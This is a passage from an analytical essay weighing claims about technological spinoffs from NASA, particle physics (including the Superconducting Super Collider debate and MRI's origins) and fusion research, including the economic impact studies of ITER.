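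It is hard to tell how much of this research reached commercial manufacturers, a task Butrica compares to nailing Jell-O to a wall. He instead asked, as a thought experiment, what happened after NASA closed its Electronics Research Center in 1970. The following May, a faulty $5 chip caused the loss of a spacecraft worth about $60 million, and NASA later spent about $4 million replacing suspect chips for its Skylab space station. These failures are only weak evidence that the centre had been useful to NASA, since faulty parts had also delayed NASA's Ranger Moon probes in 1963. They are no evidence that other chip buyers benefited.

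### Surveys and patents

Researchers have also tried to judge NASA's contribution across many inventions at once. For *Mission-Oriented R & D and the Advancement of Technology* (1972), Robbins, Kelley and Elliott chose twelve fields, including cryogenics, telemetry and integrated circuits, and asked leading experts to name the major developments of the previous decade. They then interviewed NASA scientists, engineers and administrators and searched the technical literature to find out what NASA had contributed to each development. Starting from the experts' lists made it harder to pick out only NASA's successes.

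Most of the contributions the team found were incremental, and major leaps were relatively rare. Gas turbine engines, for example, had become much more efficient through a long series of small improvements. Almost a quarter of NASA's contributions had commercial uses, while more than half had military or aerospace uses. In most cases NASA had sped up an advance that would have happened anyway. The main exceptions were in fields close to its missions, such as cryogenics, where more of the advances would probably never have happened without it. The team rated NASA's economic impact as moderate and its direct social impact as low.

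The study has obvious weaknesses. NASA paid for it, and NASA staff helped to identify the contributions. The team also chose fields in which the agency was active, so the results are weak evidence about the rest of the economy. Still, the finding that NASA mostly sped things up is plausible, and it is more modest than an agency's supporters would want from a study the agency paid for. To estimate the value of that speedup, an economist would need to know how many years NASA saved in each case.

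In *Analysis of technical spin-off effects of space-related R and D* (1991), Ulrich Schmoch and other German researchers distrusted interviews because people in companies often overlook possible spinoffs and credit space research with inventions that came from elsewhere. Instead, they collected about 3,000 space patents filed since 1975 and looked for later patents in other fields that cited them. In the 1990 conference version, which Pike quotes, they reported that an invention very rarely moved from a purely space-related source to an unrelated field. Usually both the original technology and its later use served several purposes. Many of the standard examples of spinoffs dated from the research boom of the 1960s.

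Patents are more objective than interviews, but they miss inventions that were never patented. Yost and Kubokawa apparently never patented temper foam, so a study of patents could have missed one of NASA's best-known genuine spinoffs. The sample also begins in 1975, so it leaves out patents from the Apollo years. Bainbridge suspected that those years offered the most opportunities because NASA was developing so much technology from scratch. If he is right, Apollo's record may be a poor guide to what later space programs would produce.

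### Ten cents on the dollar

Pike calculated his return of ten cents on the dollar from a study by the Chapman Research Group. The study examined about 250 commercial uses of NASA technology, according to UNITEX Network's *Study Identifies Economic Benefits from NASA Technology Spinoffs* (1989). Together, these uses accounted for more than $21 billion in sales and savings. Pike counted only the $5 billion from spinoffs in the strict sense, which included $1.6 billion from medical instruments. NASA's contribution to the remaining $16 billion ranged from large to very small.

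Leaving out that $16 billion changes the result considerably, as the table shows. The first row is Pike's own calculation before he rounded it up.

| Share of the other $16 billion credited to NASA | Total credited to NASA | Sales and savings per dollar of budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 billion | 9 cents |
| 10 percent | $6.6 billion | 12 cents |
| Half | $13 billion | 24 cents |
| All | $21 billion | 39 cents |

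None of these figures measures net benefit. Most of the money from a sale covers wages, materials and other costs, and those workers and materials could have produced something else. If a fifth of the $5 billion was a net gain, the return falls to less than two cents. But sales figures also miss some benefits, since patients may value a medical device at far more than its price. A pilot study, *Measuring the Returns to NASA Life Sciences Research and Development*, used value added, a somewhat better measure, and attributed more than $1.5 billion in value added at fifteen firms to NASA's research. It described benefits to society, such as patients avoiding surgery, but left them out of its totals.

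Dividing by the whole budget is also misleading because it in effect treats NASA's missions as worthless. The $54 billion paid for space shuttle flights and planetary probes as well as any spinoffs.

Pike went further and described NASA's return as about 100 times worse than that of the commercial economy. That would require ordinary business investments to return about ten dollars for every dollar invested, but earlier in the same essay he gives the typical commercial return as 20 percent.

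His calculation is still a useful check on bigger claims. Even if NASA gets full credit for every sale that Chapman found, its catalogued products brought in 39 cents per dollar of budget, far less than the seven dollars that supporters often cite. The seven-dollar figure comes from economic models that try to capture effects on the whole economy. The catalogue also misses most of the small improvements that Robbins and colleagues found, so the true total could be higher than Chapman's.

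### What case histories can establish

Case histories are useful for establishing who did what and when. Dates and patents are enough to show that NASA did not invent Teflon and that Apollo did not lead to the invention of the chip. The history of temper foam shows that government research on one problem can produce something useful for another. But a government can't use a collection of successes to estimate how often this happens.

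Historians can't observe a 1960s without Apollo, but they can check whether anyone else was close to the same invention. The sociologist Robert Merton showed that several people often make the same invention at about the same time. Kilby and Noyce invented the chip within a year of each other, which strongly suggests that someone would soon have invented it even if one of them had failed. Where nobody else was close, as may have been true in parts of cryogenics, a program has a stronger claim to credit for the invention.

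The existence of rivals is weaker evidence of how long the chip would have been delayed without Apollo, and even a short delay matters for such a valuable technology. American shipments grew from 4.5 million chips in 1963 to 635 million in 1971. If Apollo brought that growth forward by a year, the benefit could easily exceed the benefit of everything in NASA's catalogue. But Apollo contributed almost nothing if Minuteman and Fairchild's price cut would have produced the same growth on the same schedule. The surviving evidence about orders and prices is consistent with both possibilities.

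## Particle physics and the fight over the Superconducting Super Collider

Physicists argued about the spinoffs of the Superconducting Super Collider while Congress was still deciding whether to pay for it, whereas historians worked out Apollo's role in the development of the microchip long after the Moon landings. Between President Reagan's endorsement of the collider in January 1987 and Congress's cancellation of it in October 1993, supporters promised practical benefits, and several of the country's best-known physicists told Congress that some of those promises were false.

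### What supporters promised

The collider's most prominent supporter was Leon Lederman, who directed Fermilab and won a Nobel Prize in 1988. *Good-bye to the SSC* (1995), by the historian Daniel Kevles, reports that Lederman admitted the main reason to build the machine was curiosity. But he and his allies also listed spinoffs from earlier accelerators, including radiation for treating cancer, intense light for etching finer patterns on chips, and ways of sifting huge amounts of data. They promised that one of the small accelerators feeding the main ring would supply protons to a cancer clinic on the site. They also expected the project to lead to better superconductors, which could be used in power generation and magnetically levitated trains.

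The medical claims had a real basis. Webre reported that one person in eight would receive radiation therapy for cancer at some point, and hospitals use small accelerators to provide much of it. The cover of the spring 1993 issue of *Beam Line*, the magazine of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, shows a simulated therapy accelerator firing electrons at 20 million electron volts. But the Super Collider's protons were to reach 20 trillion electron volts, a million times as much and of no use in treating cancer. The proposed clinic needed only a small accelerator, which the government could have bought without building the 53-mile ring.

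The most disputed claim was about magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Lederman told the House Budget Committee that work on superconducting magnets for Fermilab and other accelerators had "enabled" it. Henson Moore, the deputy secretary of energy, went further and indicated to a congressional committee that MRI had come from magnet research for the Super Collider itself. That can't be right, because Congress first paid for research on the collider in 1984, and by 1988 about 2,000 MRI scanners were already in place. By then the collider project had built eight prototypes of its main magnet, and only two were at least partly successful.

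### The physicists who objected

Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate at Princeton, studied condensed matter physics, which covers semiconductors and superconductors. In *The Case Against the SSC* (1987), he wrote that he opposed the project only because it competed for resources that other work needed more. He rejected the idea that the only fundamental questions left were about the very small and the very large, since nobody could yet explain the newest superconductors, how snowflakes form, or how the mind works.

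In 1989 Anderson told Congress that, dollar for dollar, condensed-matter physics had "spun off a lot more billions" than particle physics had. He also complained that high-energy physics got about ten times as much money per researcher as other fields of physics. The gap is smaller when the comparison is with all of basic science. By Webre's figures, high-energy physicists made up 3 percent of researchers and got 6.6 percent of the money, about twice the average per researcher. Anderson was making a spinoff argument of his own, and his field stood to gain from it, but he had good evidence, since the transistor came from research on solids.

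Lederman replied that every major project has critics, and that nobody would have built the pyramids or the Panama Canal if unanimity were required. In *The SSC Deserves Better Criticism*, he added that Anderson had also argued against Fermilab in a 1971 article, and that all of Anderson's projections had proved wrong. Even if they had, Anderson could still be right about which field had produced more for its money.

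Other critics were harsher. *Can the US Afford the Super Collider?*, an August 1992 opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes James Krumhansl, a past president of the American Physical Society, calling claims about the collider's spinoffs, and those of particle physics generally, "fictitious and ethically irresponsible". Taken literally, the charge is too broad, because accelerators are used to treat cancer. Anderson made a narrower charge, that officials were misleading Congress with false claims and that particle physicists he admired were letting them do it.

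Nicolaas Bloembergen, another Nobel laureate, helped develop the theory behind MRI in the 1940s. He testified in 1991 that neither MRI nor the superconducting magnet industry had come mainly from accelerators. He later wrote to a Fermilab official that "MRI would be alive and well today even if Fermilab had never existed".

The theorist Steven Weinberg (not Alvin Weinberg of Oak Ridge) defended the collider without relying on spinoffs. In 1967 he had helped show that electromagnetism and the weak nuclear force are two forms of a single force. The theory relied on an undiscovered particle, the Higgs boson, to explain why other particles have mass. He told Congress that physicists were "desperate" for the collider because they were "stuck" without it in their search for a final theory of nature. He was arguing from mission value, and he was honest about what the money would buy. But his argument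 doesn't help a legislator compare the collider with a telescope or a biology laboratory, whose supporters can also appeal to knowledge.

Peter Woit's blog post *Anderson 90th* quotes Anderson's memory of leaving a hearing behind Steven Weinberg. A senator stopped to thank Weinberg effusively for his role in developing MRI, which had helped a sick relative. Anderson found this hard to accept because he thought that he and his close friends had done most of the basic research behind the scanner's magnets.

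### Magnetic resonance imaging

An MRI scanner puts a patient in a strong magnetic field and sends in radio waves. The nuclei of hydrogen atoms in the body respond at a frequency that depends on the field, and a computer turns their signals into a picture. Hahn and Mansfield (1990), in *NMR and MRI in Retrospect*, credited MRI's success to the science of nuclear magnetic resonance, the computer and the availability of suitable magnets. Of these, accelerators can plausibly be credited only with helping to make the magnets available.

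Nuclear magnetic resonance is the response of atomic nuclei in a magnetic field to radio waves. Isidor Rabi won the 1944 Nobel Prize for discovering it. In 1946 Felix Bloch at Stanford and Edward Purcell in Massachusetts separately detected it in ordinary matter, and they shared the 1952 prize, as George Pake (1993) recounts in *Nuclear Magnetic Resonance in Bulk Matter*. They were studying atomic nuclei, but their method didn't depend on accelerators.

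Magnetic resonance imaging came in the 1970s. APS explains that if the magnetic field is stronger in one place than another, the frequency of each signal shows where it came from. The chemist Paul Lauterbur and the physicist Peter Mansfield developed this idea and later shared a Nobel Prize for it. For getting doctors interested, NIST, the American standards agency, also credits the physician Raymond Damadian and a government group that experimented on mice. Some of that group were NIST staff, so the agency has a stake in this account.

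Early scanners could use ordinary magnets, but superconducting ones give a stronger and steadier field. They became practical after 1961, when Bell Labs reported that a compound of niobium and tin could carry large currents in a very strong field. The following year, researchers at Atomics International showed that an alloy of niobium and titanium, which is much easier to draw into wire, was also suitable. Most scanners and large accelerators came to use this alloy. In 1968 the Oxford Instrument Company made a superconducting magnet for magnetic resonance studies in biochemistry, several years before Fermilab started building magnets for the Tevatron, its superconducting accelerator.

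Fermilab's best spinoff claim is that it helped develop the superconducting wire industry. According to Judy Jackson's 1993 article in *Beam Line*, the laboratory was practically the only American customer for niobium-titanium in 1974. Its staff ordered about 15,000 pounds at once because they believed the supplier would never learn to make the alloy in quantity if they bought it by the pound. They then gave wire companies a standard kit, a copper can filled with 2,100 alloy rods in copper tubes, and paid them to draw each can into more than 200,000 feet of wire. The quality of the first wire varied wildly. Fermilab tested it, rejected what fell short, and sent a specialist round the factories every two weeks. By 1982 the one remaining wire supplier, Intermagnetics, was turning 150 cans at a time into highly uniform wire.

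Intermagnetics later became a leading maker of MRI magnets. Its co-founder Carl Rosner (2012), in *Intermagnetics Remembered*, gives evidence for both sides. One of his sales managers thought the Fermilab order had taught the company the large-scale manufacturing and quality control it needed for the MRI market. But Intermagnetics learned to build magnets big enough for a human body from two other orders, from the University of Wisconsin in 1976 and General Dynamics soon afterwards. Rosner also complained that government laboratories "claimed credit for private industry achievements" whenever anyone asked what their research was good for.

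He also had a commercial grievance. Fermilab bought the alloy itself, so Intermagnetics couldn't mark it up, and he told Jackson that this had left American firms too poor to compete when the MRI market grew. Fermilab also published what it learned, so foreign competitors could use it for free. Publishing was good for patients everywhere, but it weakens the argument that the accelerator gave American industry an advantage. Bruce Chrisman, a Fermilab manager, replied that if the companies had marked up the alloy, the government would have refused to build the accelerator and there would have been no market.

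*Deconstruction*, an article in the particle physics magazine *Symmetry*, claims that before the Tevatron nobody made superconducting coil even on the smaller scale that MRI could use. This may be true of mass production, but Intermagnetics was building human-sized magnets while Fermilab was still developing its own. Siemens Healthineers, which now owns Oxford Instruments' former magnet business, says the business made the first superconducting magnet for whole-body MRI.

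Particle physics also helped in Britain. *Magnet technology in MRI scanners leads to better care at lower cost*, published by the British research funder UKRI, reports that Oxford Instruments got important parts of its early technology from a public laboratory at Harwell. UKRI also says that MRI grew out of CERN's work. This gives CERN far too much credit, because Bloch and Purcell published their discovery of nuclear magnetic resonance eight years before CERN existed.

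Nobody has measured how much Fermilab sped up MRI, but the dates give a rough limit. Fermilab and its suppliers took about eight years to learn to make good wire in bulk, so MRI companies starting from nothing might have lost up to that long. The actual delay would probably have been shorter, because manufacturers already had some experience. One firm, according to CERN Courier, had supplied 47,800 kilograms of superconductor for a particle detector at Argonne National Laboratory. Hospitals were also willing to pay more than a million dollars for a scanner, which would have given companies a good reason to learn quickly. A gain of two or three years seems plausible, and could still be worth a great deal. Since the Argonne detector was also built for particle physics, the field as a whole deserves somewhat more credit than Fermilab alone. Jackson put it fairly when she wrote that high-energy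 physics "did not invent MRI" but had helped to get the superconducting industry ready for it.

### CT scanning

Webre was sceptical of many spinoff claims, but he accepted that engineers had developed computed tomography (CT) scanners with software written to recognise patterns in particle detectors. A CT scanner takes X-ray measurements of the body from many angles, and a computer uses them to construct a cross-section. The history of the scanner's invention gives little support to the claim that it was developed with particle-physics software.

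Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British electronics and music company EMI, had the idea for the CT scanner in 1967. He was working on pattern recognition, but to get computers to recognise things like printed characters, and he wasn't using software from particle physics. Doctors at a London hospital first scanned a patient with his machine in 1971.

Allan Cormack, who shared the 1979 Nobel Prize in medicine with Hounsfield, is a better example for particle physics. He was a nuclear physicist who became interested in the problem in 1956, when a hospital in Cape Town needed someone to supervise its use of radioactive isotopes. He published his mathematical method in 1963 and 1964, but Hounsfield didn't know about it and found his own. Early scanners also detected X-rays with crystals and light-sensitive tubes like those physicists used to count particles. The field therefore contributed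 a trained person and some useful components, but Hounsfield would very likely have built the scanner without Cormack.

### The Budget Office's forecast

Webre's study for the Congressional Budget Office also tried to predict what the Super Collider would produce, and drew four lessons from earlier government programs. Two came from the first computers and chips, where agencies did best when they needed the technology themselves and when they bought much of the early output. Third, no single program was responsible for a whole complex technology. Each federal computer project, for example, added one new element to the modern computer. Fourth, many promising technologies failed, though some failures left something useful behind. In the late 1950s the Navy paid for a type of thin-film circuit that failed, but the work improved a printing technique that chipmakers later needed.

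Webre concluded from these lessons that the collider would lead to at most one or two major technological developments, and possibly none. He rejected a CERN study of its own suppliers that suggested accelerators did better. Superconducting magnets were the best prospect, because the collider needed them and would buy most of the supply. In computing, the collider would be one demanding customer among many, and its designers planned to use standard equipment for its network.

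Even the magnets looked unpromising as a source of spinoffs. The collider needed about 2,000 a year, several times what American companies made. Webre expected the industry to grow rapidly for two or three years and then shrink back towards its original size. During the boom, other customers might not be able to get magnets and might redesign their products to avoid needing them. When it ended, manufacturers would have large factories and few buyers.

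The collider could have prevented this collapse if it had made magnets cheap enough for new uses, but the expected savings were small. Labour and processing made up only about 27 percent of a magnet's cost, so saving a fifth of that would cut the price by 5.4 percent. Cheaper cable might save another 3 to 6 percent. The total, about 8 to 11 percent, is even lower than Webre's estimate of 10 to 15. Webre also doubted that the work would help with the new ceramic superconductors, which operate at higher temperatures, because the collider's engineers were mainly learning how to make very fine metal filaments.

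The Tevatron's wire was valuable because hospitals started buying MRI scanners just as Fermilab's orders were ending, which Fermilab hadn't planned for in 1974. Webre could see no similar new market in 1988, but he might have missed one. Still, at least some of the spinoffs didn't require a collider. Webre noted that industry was already benefiting from the collider's magnet research, which Congress could continue to fund while putting off construction.

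### The World Wide Web

The World Wide Web came out of particle physics, and it is a far bigger spinoff than anything the collider's supporters promised. In March 1989 Tim Berners-Lee, a British programmer at CERN, proposed a system for keeping track of the laboratory's information. Thousands of physicists came and went, using computers that often couldn't share files, and the laboratory lost knowledge when they left. By the end of 1990 he had written the first web browser and server. In April 1993 CERN gave up its rights to the software so that anyone could use it for free. When Congress cancelled the Super Collider six months later, there were only a few hundred websites, and hardly anyone could have guessed how important the web would become.

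CERN supplied the problem and the managers who let Berners-Lee work on it, although it wasn't physics. Its decision to give the web software away may have mattered even more. The University of Minnesota's rival system, Gopher, was popular at first, but the university put many users off in early 1993 by announcing that it would charge some of them.

Much of what made the Web possible and popular came from outside CERN. The internet grew out of research for the US Defense Department. Ted Nelson, an American writer, coined the word "hypertext" for linked documents in the 1960s. Mosaic, the browser that made the Web popular, came from a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. With so many of the pieces available, someone would probably have built something similar within a few years, though a company might have kept it private and charged for it. CERN can therefore take credit for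 an earlier and more open Web. Even that might be worth more than everything its member states have spent on the laboratory, but nobody can say how much the world would have lost with a more closed Web.

The Web's invention at CERN is a poor guide to what another accelerator would produce. Berners-Lee was solving an office problem that had little to do with magnets or beam energy. Any large international organisation with a good computing department might have had the same problem, and a new laboratory would use the existing Web. The Web is also a single success picked out after the fact. Webre cites a survey that found more than 200 large research facilities in the United States alone in the mid-1980s, 17 of them for particle physics, and none of them invented it. Supporters of CERN's proposed Future Circular Collider can reasonably say that big laboratories occasionally produce enormous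 spinoffs, but they have no grounds for expecting one from this collider.

### Why Congress cancelled the collider

In June 1989 the collider's supporters easily won a vote in the House. In October 1993, after years of promising practical benefits, they lost by 282 votes to 143. Between the two votes, the spinoff argument changed much less than the collider's cost, the state of the federal budget and world politics.

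AIP listed the likely reasons within days of the decision. The estimated cost had more than doubled. Voters wanted a smaller deficit, and the project had no accounting system that could accurately track its spending. New members of the House opposed it by 81 to 32, but Kevles points out that it would have lost even without their votes, since returning members opposed it by 200 to 111.

The project also needed $1.7 billion from abroad, but by 1992 the only pledge was $50 million worth of equipment and other help from India. The spinoff argument may have discouraged foreign contributions. The Scientist reported that both sides in the House wanted other countries to share the cost, but neither wanted to give up the technological spinoffs. Japan had little reason to pay for a machine that American politicians were promoting as a way to compete with it.

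Kevles thinks the end of the Cold War mattered most. Nuclear physics had unexpectedly led to the atomic bomb, and for decades Congress paid for particle physics partly in case it produced another surprise that the Soviet Union might otherwise find first. This was also a spinoff argument, and a much more powerful one than the promise of cancer treatment or faster trains. Senator Dave Durenberger of Minnesota said he would have kept funding the collider if the country still faced such a rival and the project would improve national security.

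Jobs were another weakness for the collider. Most of the contract money went to five states, and Texas received the largest share. The space station had many of the same problems, but it supported more jobs in more places, and Congress kept it. A spokesman for the collider told AIP that it had been big enough to attract attention but too small for its jobs to save it.

It is less clear how much the physicists' attacks on the spinoff claims mattered. Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican who led the opposition in the House, joked that the collider would not cure cancer or male-pattern baldness, or win the World Series for the Chicago Cubs. AIP's *Opening Round in Superconducting Super Collider Debate* (1993) reports him saying that a talk with a former officer of the American Physical Society "got me on the trail to where I am right now". The two may have talked mainly about cost, however,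 and Woit doubts that the scientists' testimony mattered much compared with where the money would be spent.

Boehlert called the Super Collider good science that the country couldn't afford. In 1994 he welcomed the idea of joining CERN's Large Hadron Collider instead. Webre had estimated that joining would cost the United States between $600 million and $1 billion, compared with at least $4.5 billion for the Super Collider. Webre had also warned that joining would bring few spinoffs to American industry unless American companies won contracts.

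## Fusion research and its by-products during a long wait

CERN's physicists used their accelerators to discover the Higgs boson. Fusion researchers have worked towards a power station since the 1950s, but nobody has built one, so their supporters have needed by-products more to justify the money already spent.

### Seventy years of target dates

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. In 1980 the US Congress passed a law that aimed for a working demonstration plant by about 2000. *The impact of the UK's public investments in UKAEA fusion research* (Herr, Duke and colleagues, 2020) projected that ITER would produce a net energy gain in 2035 and that its planned successor, the demonstration plant DEMO, would generate electricity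 in 2050, 30 years after publication. ITER's full operation has since slipped to 2039.

Defenders reply that the early dates depended on funding that never came. In 1976 American planners drew up several schedules for fusion research, and under the cheapest they expected never to reach a working reactor. The 1980 law was based on the budget roughly doubling, but Congress cut it over the following decade. Lack of funding is a fair excuse for missing the 2000 date, but a weaker one for ITER, whose delays and costs have both grown.

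As of September 2026, no fusion experiment had produced more electricity than its facility used, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth* (2026). One machine, the National Ignition Facility in California, has passed an easier test, getting more energy out of the fuel than its lasers put in. In December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel capsule and its casing, and the fuel released 3.15, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. In *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, published on Commonwealth Fusion Systems' own blog, Shankland (2026) expects the next success to come from SPARC, a tokamak the company is building in Massachusetts. At ITER, workers installed the seventh of the core's nine sections in late November, and Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) gives mid-2027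 as the latest date for installing the other two.

Investors are nevertheless optimistic. Fusion start-ups raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in any previous full year. One of them, Helion, plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). In December the European Commission published a strategy that includes two new test facilities. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils fusion energy roadmap, pledging power plants and pilot facilities* (2026) describes the strategy as a path to commercialisation by 2034, but Feore points out that 2034 is the deadline for having regulation and finance in place, not for generating electricity.

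### What fusion researchers counted

To compile the inventory of by-products that Congress had requested, Wendt and colleagues sent a questionnaire to more than 1,000 people in fusion and related fields and received 100 responses. They grouped the applications into eleven categories, from lighting to waste treatment.

Some entries have a clear link to fusion. Researchers at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory knew how to heat fusion fuel with radio waves, and with the Department of Agriculture they used the same method to pasteurise eggs in their shells without cooking the white. The department estimated that treating every American egg could prevent more than 110,000 cases of salmonella a year, which is a forecast of what the method could do if the whole industry adopted it. General Atomics, a company that runs a tokamak for the government, used its experience of switching magnets in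 precise sequence to build an electric catapult for aircraft carriers. (The subcommittee's vice-chair worked there.)

Other entries only share some physics with fusion. The inventory includes fluorescent lamps, which went on sale in 1938, and the magnetron, which powered radar sets in the Second World War. Both are older than any fusion program. The questionnaire allowed such answers because it covered anything "supported by or otherwise connected to" the work of the government's fusion office. It also included a question about whether the office had paid for the work directly, but the published tables don't separate those entries from the rest.

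Wendt and colleagues called the economic impact "unquestionably large", while admitting that most of the data were 10 to 15 years old and that fusion's share was hard to separate from other contributions. Amitava Bhattacharjee thought the draft neglected scientific discoveries, such as early work on chaos and on solitons, which are waves that keep their shape as they travel, according to meeting minutes from the government's fusion advisory committee (FESAC, 2015). The final version mentions both near the start. These discoveries may have mattered more than the eggs, but there is no good way to estimate their monetary value.

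### Chips, magnets and a cancer treatment

Chipmakers use plasma, a gas in which some atoms have lost electrons, to etch patterns into silicon and lay down thin films. Fusion fuel is a far hotter plasma. Irving Langmuir of General Electric named plasma in 1928 while studying electrical discharges in gases, and by about 1970 engineers in the chip industry were using it to strip unwanted coatings from silicon. Wendt and colleagues note that many basic ideas in plasma physics came from research on these cooler plasmas, so fusion researchers borrowed from that research as well as adding to it.

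Fusion research improved the use of plasmas in chipmaking, mainly by training people who went on to work in the industry. The fusion office also supports research on cool plasmas. One problem in chipmaking is that dust can grow inside the plasma, hover above the silicon and fall when the power goes off, ruining the chips underneath. Solving this would be valuable, but scientists can study it in a small chamber, without a tokamak.

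Fusion research can claim more credit for superconducting magnets, though it didn't originate them. ITER needed more than 500 tonnes of wire made from niobium-tin, the Bell Labs compound, when the world made about 15 tonnes a year. Its suppliers raised output to about 100 tonnes a year. Fermilab had earlier prompted a similar increase in production of the wire used in hospital scanners.

Magnet research for fusion at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also led to a smaller machine for treating cancer with protons. According to Wendt and colleagues, it was about 40 times smaller than a conventional one and cost roughly a tenth as much. The company Mevion developed the idea, and a hospital in St Louis treated its first patient with the machine in 2013. Doctors had treated cancer with protons since 1954, when they borrowed a physics accelerator at Berkeley. Fusion researchers invented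 neither the therapy nor the superconductor, but the smaller machine is still a spinoff because their work made the treatment practical for more hospitals.

The case for boron neutron capture therapy is weaker. A patient receives a drug containing boron, which collects in the tumour. Doctors then aim neutrons at the tumour, and the boron atoms split and kill the cells around them. An American physicist, Gordon Locher, proposed this in 1936, and doctors first tried it in 1951 with neutrons from a nuclear reactor. Few hospitals can have a reactor, so the therapy needed a compact source of neutrons. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built one around a type of ion source also used in heating systems for fusion experiments. Engineers then improved its target on a test stand at Sandia National Laboratories. According to the inventory, the device delivers a 65 percent higher dose at the centre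 of the brain than normal systems.

But in 2020 Japan became the first country to approve an accelerator for this therapy, and that machine used a cyclotron, a type of accelerator dating from the 1930s. Fusion laboratories were improving one of several competing sources. Without their work, the therapy would probably have reached patients almost as soon.

### Europe's contracts for ITER

European officials have justified fusion research more by its jobs and contracts than by its inventions. Two consultancies, Trinomics and Cambridge Econometrics, wrote the European Commission's *Study on the impact of the ITER activities in the EU* (2018). Trinomics described it as a communication tool that would also support further requests for funding. Fusion for Energy, the EU agency that manages Europe's share of ITER, commissioned the latest successor, CSIL's *Fusion for Energy Impact on Europe’s Economy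 and Industrial Competitiveness (2018-2024)* (2026).

CSIL sorted about €5.6 billion of spending by country and industry and entered it into a model of the European economy that tracks purchases between industries and how workers spend their wages. It then removed the fusion spending and tested three assumptions about where the money would have gone instead. The table shows how much better or worse off Europe was with the fusion spending under each assumption. Output here means gross value added, and a job-year is one job lasting one year.

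| Other use of the money | Output, 2018–2024 | Job-years, 2018–2024 | Output, 2025–2039 (forecast) | Job-years, 2025–2039 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved and never spent | +€5.95 billion | +39,000 | +€9.88 billion | +67,400 |
| Lower taxes | +€3.95 billion | +16,800 | +€3.67 billion | +8,500 |
| General investment | +€0.37 billion | +5,500 | −€0.99 billion | −12,700 |

Fusion for Energy's announcement, *Europe’s economy benefits from F4E activities according to new study*, opens with the nearly €6 billion from the first row. That figure is measured against a scenario in which governments take the money out of the economy altogether, which is hardly a realistic alternative. The advantage nearly vanishes when the comparison is with general investment, and in the forecast it becomes a loss. The two earlier studies also found only small advantages over other spending, €132 million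 for 2008 to 2017 and €104 million for 2008 to 2019.

Even the general investment comparison is a poor measure of opportunity cost, because the model spreads the money across each country's existing industries in proportion to their size. Nobody tested what would have happened if Europe had spent the money on batteries or medical research. The averages also hide large differences between countries. France, where ITER is being built, received about 60 percent of the contract payments. Poland would have had 4,600 more job-years under the general investment program.

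The model leaves out the value of fusion power and most of what firms might later do with new skills. CSIL surveyed 266 suppliers to look for such effects, and 61 answered. Two-thirds of those said their staff had acquired new skills, and about half reported better products or processes. But when CSIL compared company accounts, it found no statistically significant effect on sales or assets within two years. It counted only 33 families of related patents since 2008. Some inventions may have gone unused, because contractors complained that ITER's rules on intellectual property were restrictive, and Fusion for Energy had one technology transfer officer where CERN had 25.

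The 2018 study also included success stories, among them Bruker Biospin, whose work for ITER was said to have benefited medicine. Trinomics, together with the Commission and Fusion for Energy, chose the companies from about 30 that were willing to take part, a process that probably favored companies with benefits to report.

Herr and colleagues estimated a much higher figure for Britain: each £1 million the government gave the UK Atomic Energy Authority, its fusion laboratory, led to between £3.7 million and £4.1 million of output. One reason is that the European Commission paid most of the running costs of the Joint European Torus, a large tokamak that the laboratory ran in Oxfordshire. Attracting foreign money is good for Britain, but it doesn't make Europe as a whole richer. Herr and colleagues also warned that much of the output would have existed anyway. They did not know how much was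 new, but if it was only a tenth, Britain lost £0.6 million on every million spent. About 30 percent had to be new for the country to break even.

### Would anyone want the reactor?

All these studies leave out the benefits of future fusion power, which supporters expect to be enormous. Lawrence Lidsky, an associate director of MIT's fusion centre, thought even a successful reactor might be worth little. In *The Trouble with Fusion* (1983), he objected to the fuel that most programs planned to use, a mixture of deuterium and tritium, which are two forms of hydrogen. About 80 percent of the reaction's energy comes out as fast neutrons, which weaken the reactor's walls and make them radioactive. Repairs would be slow because people couldn't go inside. The reactor would also produce much less power for its size than an ordinary nuclear reactor, so it would cost more, and electricity companies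 would have no reason to buy it.

One reply is that customers might pay extra for safety. Herr and colleagues note that fusion involves no chain reaction and that its radioactive waste should be safe to recycle or dispose of within 100 years. Another reply is that magnets have improved. Other things being equal, a tokamak's power per unit volume rises with the fourth power of its magnetic field, so doubling the field gives sixteen times the power. Newer superconductors allow much stronger fields than the superconductors of 1983 did, and companies such as Commonwealth Fusion Systems are using them to design smaller machines.

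Stronger magnets allow a smaller reactor, but its smaller wall has to absorb more neutrons per square metre, which makes the neutron problem harder. Wendt and colleagues still listed neutron damage among the field's main unsolved problems in 2015. Lidsky's argument about cost remains untested because nobody has built a fusion plant. If he was right, by-products would have to justify nearly the whole program, and governments could have paid for the egg pasteuriser, the neutron source and the research on chips without the program.

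### Companies that sell the by-products

Lidsky wanted more work on fuels that release few neutrons. TAE Technologies, a California company founded in 1998, is trying to use one, a mixture of hydrogen and boron that must be heated to more than a billion degrees. In the meantime it has started two other businesses. TAE Life Sciences makes neutron sources for boron therapy, using a type of accelerator that Russian physicists proposed for that purpose in the 1990s. The company's fusion experiments need sudden bursts of power, and TAE Power Solutions adapts electronics from them for batteries and electric vehicles.

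These businesses don't appear to be paying for TAE's fusion research. TAE has raised more than $1 billion from investors, and in December 2025 it agreed to merge with Trump Media & Technology Group, which promised it up to $300 million in cash. TAE Life Sciences also has its own investors, who will expect a share of any profits.

Outsiders know little about these companies' sales, since private American firms don't have to publish their accounts. But a side business would have to be very large to make much difference. One with $50 million in annual sales and a 10 percent profit margin would take 200 years to earn $1 billion.

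Selling magnets takes less effort away from fusion, because a tokamak company has to develop them anyway. Tokamak Energy, a British company, has set up a division, TE Magnetics, to sell its superconducting magnets for other uses. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has supplied magnets to a fusion experiment at the University of Wisconsin. Sales to other fusion projects bring in money and practice, but they depend on those projects' budgets and would disappear if enthusiasm for fusion did.

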